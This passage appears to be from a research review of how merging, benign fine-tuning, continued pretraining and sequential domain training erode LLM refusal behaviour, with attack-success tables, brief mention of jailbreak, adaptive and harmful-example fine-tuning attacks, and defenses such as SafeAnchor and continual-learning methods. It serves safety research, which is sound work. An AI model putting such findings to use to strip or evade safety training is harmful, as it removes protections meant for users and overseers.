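Qwen and Llama look about equally safe on fixed prompts, but the adaptive test doubled Qwen's attack success rate (ASR) and hardly changed Llama's. Ma and colleagues had decided in advance to report a general gap between the two kinds of test only if it averaged more than 15 points with enough certainty. The gap did not appear in every model, so they reported the narrower finding that a low ASR on fixed prompts does not predict a low ASR on the adaptive test.

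The next test used a fixed set of known jailbreak wordings, which is a harder test than plain requests but not strictly adaptive. The plain-request figures cover 400 requests, and the jailbreak figures cover 50.

| Base model | Base alone, fixed / jailbreak | With maths at 0.6, fixed / jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% / 76% | 10% / 70% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8% / 54% | 14% / 70% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% / 64% | 2% / 60% |
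| Phi-4-mini | 12% / 16% | 14% / 14% |

Most of the models' weakness to jailbreaks was there before the merge. Gemma was the safest model on fixed prompts, yet it gave harmful answers to 64% of the jailbreaks before any merging. A developer who tested only the merged Gemma under attack would wrongly blame the merge. Only Qwen2.5-14B became noticeably weaker after the maths merge, and the difference was eight requests out of 50, which is too few to be sure the change is real.

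Merging can still destroy robustness that a base does have. With the uncensored skill, Phi-4-mini's ASR on the jailbreaks rose from 16% to 72%.

A single demanding test is not enough to settle the question either. The adaptive method that doubled Qwen2.5-7B's ASR rarely worked on Gemma, with an ASR of 0% for the base and 4% for the maths merge, although simple, known jailbreaks worked on most requests. Phi-4-mini showed the reverse, with an ASR of 28% under the adaptive method and 16% under the known jailbreaks. The two tests therefore rank these two models in opposite orders.

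### When refusal overwrites another skill

Safety training can also survive a merge at the expense of something else. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Gemma-3-1B to grade how harmful a medical prompt is on a four-level scale, and another to refuse jailbreaks. They then merged the two with coefficients of 0.5 each.

| Model | Harm graded correctly | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
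|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading copy | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal copy | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Merged by averaging | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| Merged by TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| Merged by DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

The merged models kept nearly all of their refusals but lost almost all of their grading performance. Guessing among four grades would score about 25%, and the models scored below that, so they had probably stopped giving grades in most cases.

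The directions of the two task vectors were almost unrelated, with a similarity of 0.011. But the refusal vector was four to five times as large as the grading vector in every layer, probably because its training data had 262,000 examples and the grading data about 9,000. TIES favours larger changes, so the refusal vector set the direction of change in 73.5% of the weights where the two vectors had opposite signs.

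Choudhary and colleagues then retrained the refusal copy on only 9,000 examples, which made its largest changes about 40 times rarer. Models merged by averaging or TIES still lost the grading skill, with accuracy of at most 10.5%, so the difference in the size of the changes cannot fully explain the loss. Halving the grading vector may be enough to break the skill, and adding only that vector to the base model at a weight of 0.5 would test this.

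DARE with TIES gave the opposite result after the retraining. Grading accuracy rose to 20.0%, and the share of jailbreaks refused fell to 29.2%, almost the same as the base model's 28.7%. The retrained copy refused 77.0% by itself, so the merge removed practically all of the effect of the refusal training. When two vectors conflict, the choice of merging method can determine which one's effect remains.

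### Merging back towards the pretrained model

Some developers dilute post-training on purpose by blending a chat model with its own pretrained version. Post-training tends to make models overconfident, and Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, 2025) found that blending reduces the overconfidence and sometimes improves accuracy. The task vector here covers all of post-training, including safety training. A coefficient of 1 gives the chat model and 0 gives the pretrained one.

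Hu and colleagues measured safety across the full range in two models. ToxiGen tests for toxic language, and a higher score means a safer model. WMDP measures knowledge that could help someone build weapons, and a higher score means more of that knowledge.

| Coefficient | Gemma-3-12B, ToxiGen / WMDP | Qwen2.5-7B, ToxiGen / WMDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (chat model) | 86.4 / 56.4 | 82.8 / 58.4 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 / 58.3 | 58.1 / 62.1 |
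| 0.7 | 54.6 / 58.5 | 58.3 / 62.5 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 / 58.8 | 58.5 / 62.1 |
| 0 (pretrained model) | 43.2 / 56.2 | 60.3 / 60.8 |

Removing a tenth of post-training erased 28 of the 43 points Gemma had gained on ToxiGen and all of Qwen's gain. The blended Gemma model still followed instructions almost as well as the chat model (76.2% compared with 77.1%), so an ordinary check of its usefulness would not have revealed the change.

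Hazardous knowledge barely changed, as one would expect if post-training had left that knowledge in place. Hu and colleagues argue that no blend is less safe than the pretrained model, which anyone can already download. Their own results only roughly support this, because every Qwen blend scored slightly worse on ToxiGen than the pretrained Qwen.

Neither test measures refusal, however. Gemma scored exactly 43.2 on ToxiGen at every coefficient from 0 to 0.3, which suggests that the test had fixed answer choices and the model kept choosing the same one. The ToxiGen scores may therefore not reflect what the models write. The sudden drop at 0.9 is still a good reason to test refusals in such blends directly.

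Developers cannot solve the problem by using a coefficient above 1 to strengthen post-training. Hu and colleagues found that instruction-following fell from 75.4% to 10.3% as the coefficient rose from 1.1 to 2.0.

### Ingredients, coefficient and base

SkillSafe-Bench allows a rough comparison of how much the choice of skill and the merging coefficient matter, leaving aside models built to misbehave only after a merge. Swapping the maths skill for the uncensored one at full strength raised the attack success rate (ASR) by about 50 percentage points in Qwen2.5-7B and 46 in Llama-3.1-8B, but made no difference in Mistral-7B, where the ASR was 65.2% with either skill. Raising the coefficient of the uncensored skill from 0.2 to 1.0 added about 34 points in Qwen, 35 in Llama and 15 in Mistral. A small coefficient therefore limits the damage from merging in an unsafe skill, but it causes damage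 when applied to the safety training vector itself.

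## Does fine-tuning on harmless data weaken refusal?

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless examples often weakens its refusals, and in some models the rate of harmful answers rises from almost zero to more than half. Training on general instructions with helpful answers weakens refusals much more reliably than training on a narrow task such as school mathematics. Some models barely change, and a few refuse more than before.

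Most customised chat models are made by fine-tuning on harmless data, as are the specialist models that people merge. The people doing this usually aren't trying to change how the model handles dangerous requests.

### The 2023 experiments

The best-known early evidence comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat for one pass through Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. They also trained Llama on LLaVA-Instruct, which teaches a model to discuss images. GPT-4 then scored each model's replies to 330 harmful instructions on a scale of 1 to 5, and the table gives the share that scored 5.

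| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ slightly because each dataset had its own system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. After fine-tuning, requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning succeeded more often than other kinds in every case.

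The same paper reports higher rates after training on ten deliberately harmful examples, at 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 50.0% for Llama. Those results show the effect of sabotage rather than of an ordinary customer's training run, which the table covers.

### Newer, larger and hosted models

Later work confirms the effect but shows it depends heavily on the data. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained 138 versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Of these versions, 84 complied with harmful requests at least 10 percentage points more often than their originals, which was the study's threshold for counting refusal as weakened.

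Most of these runs used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves each weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, A and B, alongside it. The model then uses

W′ = W + (α/r)BA,

where r is the width of the thin matrices and α sets how strongly the addition counts. Across seven of the models, with three runs for each dataset, Alpaca weakened refusal in 21 of 21 LoRA runs, Dolly in 18 and Code-Alpaca, a set of programming instructions, in 15. MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, did so in none. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, did so only in OLMo-2-13B, where compliance rose by 23 to 35 points.

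The effect also depended on the model. Gemma-3-12B's rate of complying with harmful requests stayed within 10 points of the original model's in 11 of 15 runs. Ministral-8B already complied with 24.3% of these requests before fine-tuning, and this rose to 91.7% in its worst run. In the Qwen3 family, the LoRA runs that weakened refusal left the 8-billion-parameter model complying with 23% to 34% of requests and the 32-billion-parameter model with 13% to 22%. Larger size may therefore reduce the damage somewhat, but it did not prevent it.

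Fine-tuning on mathematics does sometimes weaken safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on GSM8K made Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B substantially less safe. Cao and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K but found almost no change in safety, so the difference in results probably comes from the training settings or the safety tests.

There is less evidence on commercially hosted models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca and Dolly. The model answered fewer harmful requests than the open models in the same study, but after training on Dolly it gave some abusive answers, including a threat to kill the user. The original model had not behaved this way. Counting refusals alone would miss such damage. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini are now old, and the results may not carry over to the strongest hosted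 models of 2026.

*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found the same effect in models that take audio.

### Training in one language, testing in another

Testing only in English can entirely miss weakened refusal. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 harmless examples with the help of an AI model, translated them into eight other languages, and used each version to fine-tune six small models from the Gemma-3, Llama-3.2 and Qwen3 families. They gave each model 440 harmful prompts in English and, if it had been fine-tuned in another language, the same prompts in that language.

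Gemma-3-4B had the largest relative rise in compliance. After training in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful prompts in Portuguese as before. But it barely changed when Hawkins and colleagues trained and tested it in English, and training in other languages generally made it comply less often in English. Anyone who tested it only in English would have concluded that it was about as safe as before, or safer.

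The three smallest models show how much the pattern varies. Each cell gives the share of harmful prompts the model complied with before and after training.

| Model | Training language | Tested in English | Tested in training language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2% → 65.5% | – |
| | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5% → 38.4% | – |
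| | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
| | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2% → 69.8% | – |
| | Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
| | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

Fine-tuning on Hindi data made Llama-3.2-1B less safe in English and safer in Hindi, the reverse of what Portuguese data did to Gemma-3-4B, so testing only in the training language would not be enough either.

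Qwen3-0.6B's apparent improvement is probably not real. The model also answered fewer harmless requests after training, which suggests that the training damaged it generally. Translation errors could distort some of the other results, especially for Irish. Native speakers judged 17% of the sampled Irish training examples inaccurate, compared with at most 2% for any other language.

Before fine-tuning, models usually complied with harmful requests less often in other languages than in English, so a large relative increase in those languages can start from a low rate. As harmful compliance rose, scores on a short general-knowledge test rose in some models and fell in others, so changes in general ability did not predict changes in safety.

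### Does the model forget what is harmful?

Qi and colleagues suggested forgetting as one possible cause of weakened refusal, since neural networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones. If a model forgot which requests were harmful, its internal states should no longer differ between harmful and harmless requests.

Cao and colleagues tested this directly. For each original model, they trained probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied those probes unchanged to every fine-tuned version. The probes read the model's internal state at the last token of the request and at the last token before the reply, which is part of the formatting that marks the start of the model's turn.

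At the end of the request, the probes worked as well as before. The gap between harmful and harmless requests was 0.97 to 1.13 times its original size in all 138 versions, including the one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the reply, however, the gap had shrunk to a median of 0.38 times its original size in versions where refusal had weakened, compared with 0.87 in versions where it had not.

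One example is a request for instructions on how to rob a bank. The request was scored just before the model's reply, on a scale where the average harmless request scores 0 and the average harmful one scores 1. It scored 1.02 in the original Llama-3.1-8B. After training on Alpaca, it scored 0.52, and the model began planning the robbery. After training on GSM8K, it scored 1.01, and the model still refused.

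Some of the probes' accuracy may come from differences in writing style, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections. On requests from new sources, the gap at the end of the request shrank to 0.84 times its original size where refusal had weakened, still much larger than the 0.46 just before the reply. A probe also shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

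*DataShield* (2026) likewise found that harmless training left models' ability to recognise harm intact. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence from restoring refusal after fine-tuning. Training on 100 harmless examples raised the attack success rate (ASR) of its Llama-3.1-8B models to between 60% and 86%, and training on just ten safety examples brought it back to zero. Starting each reply with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" also helped, without any training. This cut the ASR from 59.6% to 2.1% in one model, but only from 85.7% to 34.9% in another.

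Guo and colleagues also copied the internal state at the final layer from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9% of its preference for refusing. They take this as evidence that the fault lies in the last layers, but the evidence is weak. A model computes its next word directly from that final state, so copying it would restore the preference wherever the fault lay.

Heavy training can also cause real forgetting. After full fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. But refusals had already collapsed after 100 examples, when accuracy was still 55.0%, so the loss of general knowledge cannot explain most of the drop in refusals.

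### Harmless examples that resemble harmful ones

Some harmless examples do more damage than others. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, proposed that the dangerous ones resemble harmful examples inside the model, even if they look innocent to a reader. The gradient of an example is the direction in weight space that increases the model's error on it fastest, and training steps the opposite way. If a harmless example has gradient g and a harmful one has gradient h, a small training step on the harmless example reduces the error on the harmful answer by about

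η × (g · h),

where η is the learning rate. When the gradients point in similar directions, learning the harmless answer also makes the harmful one more likely.

Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 random Alpaca examples gave an attack success rate of 13.0%, averaged over five runs. The 100 examples most similar to harmful ones gave 66.5% or 71.0%, depending on the measure of similarity, and the 100 least similar by the gradient measure gave 3.8%. Many of the examples most similar to harmful ones were lists or mathematical answers.

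In some models, however, training examples can do damage without this resemblance. Guo and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama-3.1-8B and found an attack success rate of 76.2% after training on random examples and 52.7% after training on the examples ranked safest. When they used a second ranking method and a copy of the model with extra safety training, the examples ranked safest did slightly more damage than random ones.

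*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the gradient score from 2024 predicts damage to safety across a whole dataset. Models were trained on five groups of 1,000 examples, ranging from the highest-ranked to the lowest. The attack success rate fell steadily from the top group to the bottom in only one of six combinations of model and dataset. Qwen3-8B was safest after training on the Dolly examples that the score had ranked as most dangerous. The score seems to be informative for Llama-2 and small sets of examples, but it does not explain the damage in general.

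### The habit of always answering

Alpaca and Dolly consist almost entirely of requests followed by helpful answers. A model might simply learn from them to answer everything.

*DataShield* found that harmless training made models more compliant overall, which supports this explanation. Guo and colleagues found something similar when they measured how strongly each layer of a model favoured words that open a refusal over words that open an answer. After training on Alpaca, the signal for refusing still grew towards the last layers, but the signal for answering had grown stronger. In the extreme case, Qi and colleagues raised the rate of harmful answers to 87.3% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% in Llama-2 by training on ten examples they wrote to teach absolute obedience. Those examples were an attack, so they show only that training a model to obey can also make it comply with harmful requests.

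A lack of refusals in the training data cannot be enough by itself to weaken refusal, because GSM8K and MedQA also contain no refusals, and fine-tuning on them usually did little harm in Cao and colleagues' tests. The style of the answers may matter more. A harmful request for instructions looks much more like an Alpaca prompt than an exam question, so a habit learned on exam questions might never carry over to it.

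The habit of always answering also doesn't explain why some models became more cautious. Gemma-3-4B was fine-tuned on examples in which every request was answered, but in most of the non-English runs it then complied with fewer harmful prompts in English.

### An update against the safety change

Another explanation looks at where the weights move. Suppose safety training changed two weights by s = (0.03, 0.04), a change of length 0.05. Later, one stage of harmless fine-tuning changes the same weights by u = (−0.02, 0.01). The part of u that lies along the safety change is

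(u · s) / ‖s‖ = (−0.0006 + 0.0004) / 0.05 = −0.004.

The minus sign means that the update runs against the safety change. It undoes 0.004 of the 0.05, or 8%, so ten such stages would undo 80%. However, the update has a length of about 0.022, and nearly all of it is at right angles to s. If a model responded linearly to changes in its weights, movement at right angles to s would not affect refusals.

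In real models, safety seems to depend a great deal on weight changes outside the direction of safety training. Wang and colleagues trained one copy of each original model to prefer safe answers and another to give harmful ones, then used the resulting weight changes to define a safety direction and a danger direction. They tracked movement along both during fine-tuning on harmless data. In Qwen3-8B, trained on 5,000 Dolly examples, movement along the danger direction rose to about 6 units while a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. That movement then slowed, but the safety score dropped below 1. Movement along the safety direction stayed near zero throughout.

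Drift along the danger direction grew in all six combinations of model and dataset, although Llama-3.1-8B lost safety more evenly on Alpaca. Pushing the original weights along this direction was enough to reduce safety, which makes it more likely that the drift helped cause the damage. The near-zero result is harder to interpret, because the safety direction came from extra training on an already safe model and may differ from the change that first made the model safe. Fine-tuning could have undone part of that first change without this measurement detecting it.

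The slow start and sudden collapse fit an earlier idea, the safety basin. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, pushed the weights of four open models in random directions. Refusals held up over a certain distance and then failed abruptly, while performance on ability tests declined gradually. *AsFT* (2025) defines the basin as the nearby weights for which

S(θ + αd₁ + βd₂) ≤ a chosen threshold,

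where θ is the original set of weights, S is usually the ASR, d₁ and d₂ are random directions, and α and β are limited distances. Peng and colleagues also watched fine-tuning carry Llama-2 out of its basin, but they used harmful examples for that test. Wang and colleagues' results are better evidence about harmless data.

Staying within a certain distance of the original weights does little to guarantee that a model remains safe. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B kept an average safety score of at least 0.9 when every weight received random noise with a typical size of 0.003. Across seven billion weights, that noise moves the model about 250 units in total, but only about 0.003 units along any single direction chosen in advance. The drift along the danger direction that Wang and colleagues measured in Qwen3-8B was about 2,000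 times larger than that. Random noise is therefore a poor test of the directions that matter most for safety.

In five of the six models that Hawkins and colleagues studied, training in English shifted the model's internal boundary between harmful and harmless prompts further than training in any other language. Yet the English-trained models often stayed closest to their original rates of compliance.

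### Learning rate, passes and LoRA

Larger training steps usually reduce safety more. *DataRx* (2026) raised the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.0002 for three models and found that safety fell much further on most tasks. The higher rate also generally improved accuracy on the task, so a developer who tunes only for accuracy will tend to choose the less safe setting. Mistral, the least safe of the three to begin with, became much less safe even at the lower rate. Qi and colleagues found that smaller batches, meaning fewer examples averaged into each step, also tended to reduce safety more.

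More passes through the same data do not reliably weaken refusal further. Qi and colleagues saw no steady increase in the effect on Alpaca, and Hawkins and colleagues found the strongest effects after one pass rather than three. Refusal starts to weaken early in training. After 25 of 200 steps in the runs that Cao and colleagues tracked, the median gap just before the reply had fallen to 0.50, close to its final value of 0.45, and harmful compliance had risen by 9 points out of an eventual 22.

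LoRA is often much safer than full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. Guo and colleagues compared the two methods by fine-tuning on Alpaca. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate (ASR), then accuracy on MMLU.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% / 68.6% | 7.3% / 74.3% |
| Full, 100 examples | 75.4% / 55.0% | 63.6% / 69.7% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% / 68.2% | 4.5% / 74.2% |
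| Full, 5,000 examples | 71.2% / 28.0% | 57.9% / 50.6% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% / 65.3% | 9.1% / 71.7% |

With 100 examples, LoRA did not weaken refusal. Judging by the MMLU figures, one reason may be that LoRA changed the models less in every respect. The full fine-tuning was also aggressive, with five passes over the data and a learning rate 2.5 times the one Qi and colleagues used for the results in their 2023 table, so it is a poor guide to what careful full fine-tuning would do.

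LoRA's protection also depends on its settings. In Hawkins and colleagues' experiments, English training raised Gemma-3-1B's compliance from 30.2% to 65.5% with α/r at 8, and to 44.1% with α/r at 2. In Cao and colleagues' runs on instruction data, Llama-3.1-8B's compliance rose from 0.7% to between 34% and 59% with LoRA, and to between 54% and 84% with full fine-tuning.

Chance affects the results. In those tests, three runs with the same model, dataset and settings typically differed by 5 points, and by as much as 26.

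### Overlap and the prompt template

Fine-tuning may also weaken refusal more when its examples resemble the situations in which the model learned to refuse. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, analyse mathematically how the loss of safety depends on how similar the fine-tuning data is to the safety data and how much their contexts overlap. This is difficult to test on a model such as Llama because Meta has not released the model's safety data.

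A related idea is that fine-tuning does the most damage when the context at use matches the context in training. Prompt templates offer a more practical way to test this. A template is the fixed text that a developer wraps around each user message. It can include a safety prompt, which tells the model to be helpful but avoid harmful content. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, with several templates and tested it on 400 harmful requests. Each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR), then accuracy on GSM8K.

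| Template | Before training | Same template in training and testing | Safety prompt in testing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat format | 2.8% / 20.3% | 11.0% / 33.4% | 1.1% / 30.0% |
| Chat format with Alpaca's wording | 4.8% / 20.6% | 46.4% / 33.1% | 1.0% / 21.8% |
| Chat format with safety prompt | 0.0% / 6.5% | 18.1% / 33.5% | – |

Fine-tuning on the same mathematics problems produced an attack success rate (ASR) of 11% or 46%, depending on a few words around the problems. Including the safety prompt in training backfired, because the model then complied with 18.1% of harmful requests when the prompt was present. Lyu and colleagues recommend leaving the prompt out of training and adding it only at deployment. With the plain chat format, this kept the ASR near 1% and preserved most of the gain in mathematics, but with Alpaca's wording the model lost nearly all of that gain.

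These results also help explain why studies of fine-tuning on GSM8K disagree. Lyu and colleagues made six passes through their training data, while Cao and colleagues used only 1,600 examples, and the two teams used different models and formats.

Adding the safety prompt after fine-tuning does not undo the changes to the weights. After fine-tuning in the plain chat format, the model complied with 34.1% of the harmful requests when Lyu and colleagues removed the chat markers, up from 11.8% before fine-tuning. Anyone who downloads the model can remove them. The safety prompt also only partly protected the fine-tuned model against an attack that adds a computed string to each request. With the prompt, the attack worked 15% of the time on the fine-tuned model, compared with 2% on the original.

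## Does longer or repeated training wear safety down further?

Training a chat model on one subject after another can keep weakening its safety, but the evidence comes from a few small models and some of the figures are hard to trust. The effects of continued pretraining and of training a model to reason are even less certain.

### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining resumes the next-word training that a model had before it became an assistant, usually to teach it a new language or a specialist field. It often uses far more text than fine-tuning. For example, continued pretraining on a billion tokens uses about a thousand times as much text as fine-tuning on 5,000 examples of 200 tokens each.

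Plain text has no markers separating a user's message from a reply, and it rarely shows an assistant declining a request. Every training step rewards the model for continuing the text, which is what a pretrained model does with a harmful request. But the lack of markers might protect refusal. If fine-tuning does the most damage when the training context matches the one in which the model is used, as Lyu and colleagues' template experiments suggest, training on articles could leave behaviour in the chat format mostly intact.

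Direct before-and-after tests of continued pretraining are hard to find because developers often follow it with a new round of instruction or safety training, so tests of the finished model can't isolate the effect of the plain text. Li and Lee (2024) left out that second step in *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models*. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on a billion tokens of Traditional Chinese text, then measured toxic language and truthfulness in English and Chinese.

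| Model | Toxic replies, English / Chinese | Truthfulness, English / Chinese | Chinese prompts answered in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 20.30% / 24.80% | 39.0 / 45.9 | 79% |
| Chat model | 0.03% / 0.22% | 44.6 / 49.7 | 1% |
| Chat model after continued pretraining | 0.05% / 5.74% | 40.2 / 48.5 | 84% |

On Chinese prompts, toxicity went 22% of the way back to the pretrained level. On English prompts, toxicity hardly changed, but the model lost most of the truthfulness it had gained. Its score on a general-knowledge test rose from 46.6 to 49.1, so an ordinary ability test would not have revealed these changes.

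Toxicity on Chinese prompts may have risen partly because the model began replying in Chinese more often. The chat model answered almost every Chinese prompt in English, so its score of 0.22% is weak evidence of how it behaved when writing Chinese. In a LoRA run with a lower learning rate, the model answered 29% of Chinese prompts in Chinese, and 0.79% of its replies were toxic. When the learning rate was ten times as high, it answered 91% in Chinese, and 7.97% of its replies were toxic.

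None of this measures refusal. A clean test for a medical, legal or financial model would compare its refusals immediately before and after training on plain text.

### Medical fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning on medical questions and answers has produced conflicting results. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, gave 15 models 1,100 dangerous medical queries. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe replies to 1.6% of them. A medical version of it called UltraMedical gave unsafe replies to 61.2%, and another medical version to 4.8%.

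Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, found the opposite for UltraMedical. They gave 14 medical models and their general counterparts 270 harmful commands for a simulated hospital robot, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. Seven of the medical models, including the UltraMedical ones, were safer than their counterparts. On average, the medical models were safer by 3.4 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant.

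Safety probably had less room to get worse in the robot test, because all 17 Llama models broke medical ethics rules on more than 60% of the commands. On the written queries, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was almost perfectly safe. A medical model's developer may also have started from the pretrained model rather than the chat model, in which case the model had no safety training to lose.

*Ensuring Safety and Trust* (2024) reports that the medical model Meditron-70B was less safe than Llama3-70B-Instruct, but this does not compare the same model before and after further training either.

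### One domain after another

A company might adapt the same model to medicine one year and to law the next. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested such a sequence on Llama-2-7B-Chat in *SafeAnchor*. They used LoRA to train the model on each field in turn, with three passes over 5,000 examples each time. Their safety score averages the share of harmful requests refused, a truthfulness score and a score for lack of social bias. Higher is better, unlike with ASR.

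| Training | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| With 10% safety examples | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

Ordinary training lowered the safety score at every stage. The first stage lowered it by 14%, and each later stage lowered what was left by 21% to 29%. The order of the first three fields made little difference, with final scores between 40.5 and 44.9 across all six orders.

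The scores do not seem to fit their definition as an average of three measures, though. An average of 91.4 requires a truthfulness score of at least 74, even if the other two scores are perfect. Li and Lee measured 44.6 for the same model on the same truthfulness test, although that test can be scored in more than one way. Elsewhere, the *SafeAnchor* paper gives 91.4 as the model's starting refusal rate, so the table may show refusal rates rather than averages. The steady decline is therefore more trustworthy than the exact numbers.

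The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of new subjects from that of extra training. Fifteen passes through the medical data alone would have provided a comparison. Qi and colleagues found that extra passes through the same data did not steadily weaken refusal, which suggests that new material matters more than extra training.

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained newer models on Dolly's everyday instructions, then on school mathematics, medical exam questions and reading comprehension, with one pass through each. Averaged over the four stages, the attack success rate was 36.7% for Qwen2.5-7B (up from 2.1% before the training), 44.2% for Llama-3.1-8B (up from 3.2%) and 16.6% for Qwen3-4B.

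An average over stages cannot show whether the losses built up, and training on Dolly alone often weakens refusal. The later stages may matter too. Bach and colleagues trained Llama on random samples of the same datasets in three orders, all starting with Dolly. Its attack success rate was 31.9% in the original order, but 7.8% and 15.5% in the other two. The results varied so much between stages and runs that chance could explain some of the difference.

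### How SafeAnchor limits the loss

SafeAnchor tries to keep training from changing the weights in ways that affect safety. It uses 500 safety examples to find the directions in weight space to which the model's safe answers are most sensitive. If the columns of V are those directions and g is the gradient for the new task, the method replaces g with

g − VVᵀg.

In the earlier example with two weights, the safety change was in the direction (0.6, 0.8) and a later update was (−0.02, 0.01). Removing the update's overlap with the safety change leaves (−0.0176, 0.0132), which is at right angles to the safety change.

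Strict removal raised the safety score after training in three fields from 43.6 to 79.6, but it lowered average performance in those fields from 62.7 to 58.3. The full method relaxes the restriction in layers that matter less to safety. It also penalises changes to the model's answers on safety prompts and briefly retrains the model if its refusal rate falls by more than 5%. The full method achieved a safety score of 85.2 and average performance of 61.4.

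### Treating the loss as forgetting

Continual learning is the study of how to teach a network new tasks without losing old ones. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, used its methods to preserve refusal. They safety-trained the pretrained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals. They then fine-tuned it on only one task, so their results cannot show how safety losses build up over several stages.

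The methods work in different ways:

- EWC penalises changes to the weights that mattered most to safety.
- LwF keeps the model's final internal states on the new data close to those of the safe model.
- MagMax trains normally, then merges the safety change and the task change, keeping the larger of the two at each weight.
- A-GEM stores safety examples and removes any part of a training step that would increase the model's error on them.
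- DER stores safety examples and trains the model to keep giving each possible next token the same score as before.
- Refresh also trains on stored safety examples, with a brief unlearning step before each update.

Each cell gives the ASR, then the score on the new task.

| Method | Mathematics | Film-review sentiment | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% / 24.8 | 6.2% / 95.4 | 46.4% / 20.7 |
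| EWC | 44.8% / 23.8 | 1.6% / 92.2 | 8.7% / 8.5 |
| LwF | 2.7% / 20.4 | 2.1% / 94.5 | 4.3% / 18.9 |
| MagMax | 16.0% / 22.8 | 2.2% / 90.4 | 9.3% / 14.6 |
| A-GEM | 0.9% / 22.6 | 1.6% / 95.4 | 0.4% / 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5% / 22.0 | 0.7% / 94.4 | 0.5% / 18.9 |
| Refresh | 0.2% / 22.0 | 0.2% / 87.3 | 0.0% / 20.1 |

The three methods that stored safety examples did best, using only 250 examples for mathematics and sentiment and 500 for programming. Much of the benefit may come from just including such examples. In a harder test, where a tenth of the mathematics data was harmful, ordinary fine-tuning gave an ASR of 76.7%. Mixing safety examples into the data cut it to 5.8%, and DER cut it to 2.3%. Guo, Wu and Yiu's table shows that mixing was much less effective over several stages.

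LwF protected refusal without any stored safety examples, which suggests that keeping the model's internal states stable can be enough to preserve it. However, mathematics accuracy fell by 4.4 points. In the tests with some harmful data, LwF's over-refusal rate was at most 3.0%, compared with up to 16.1% for DER.

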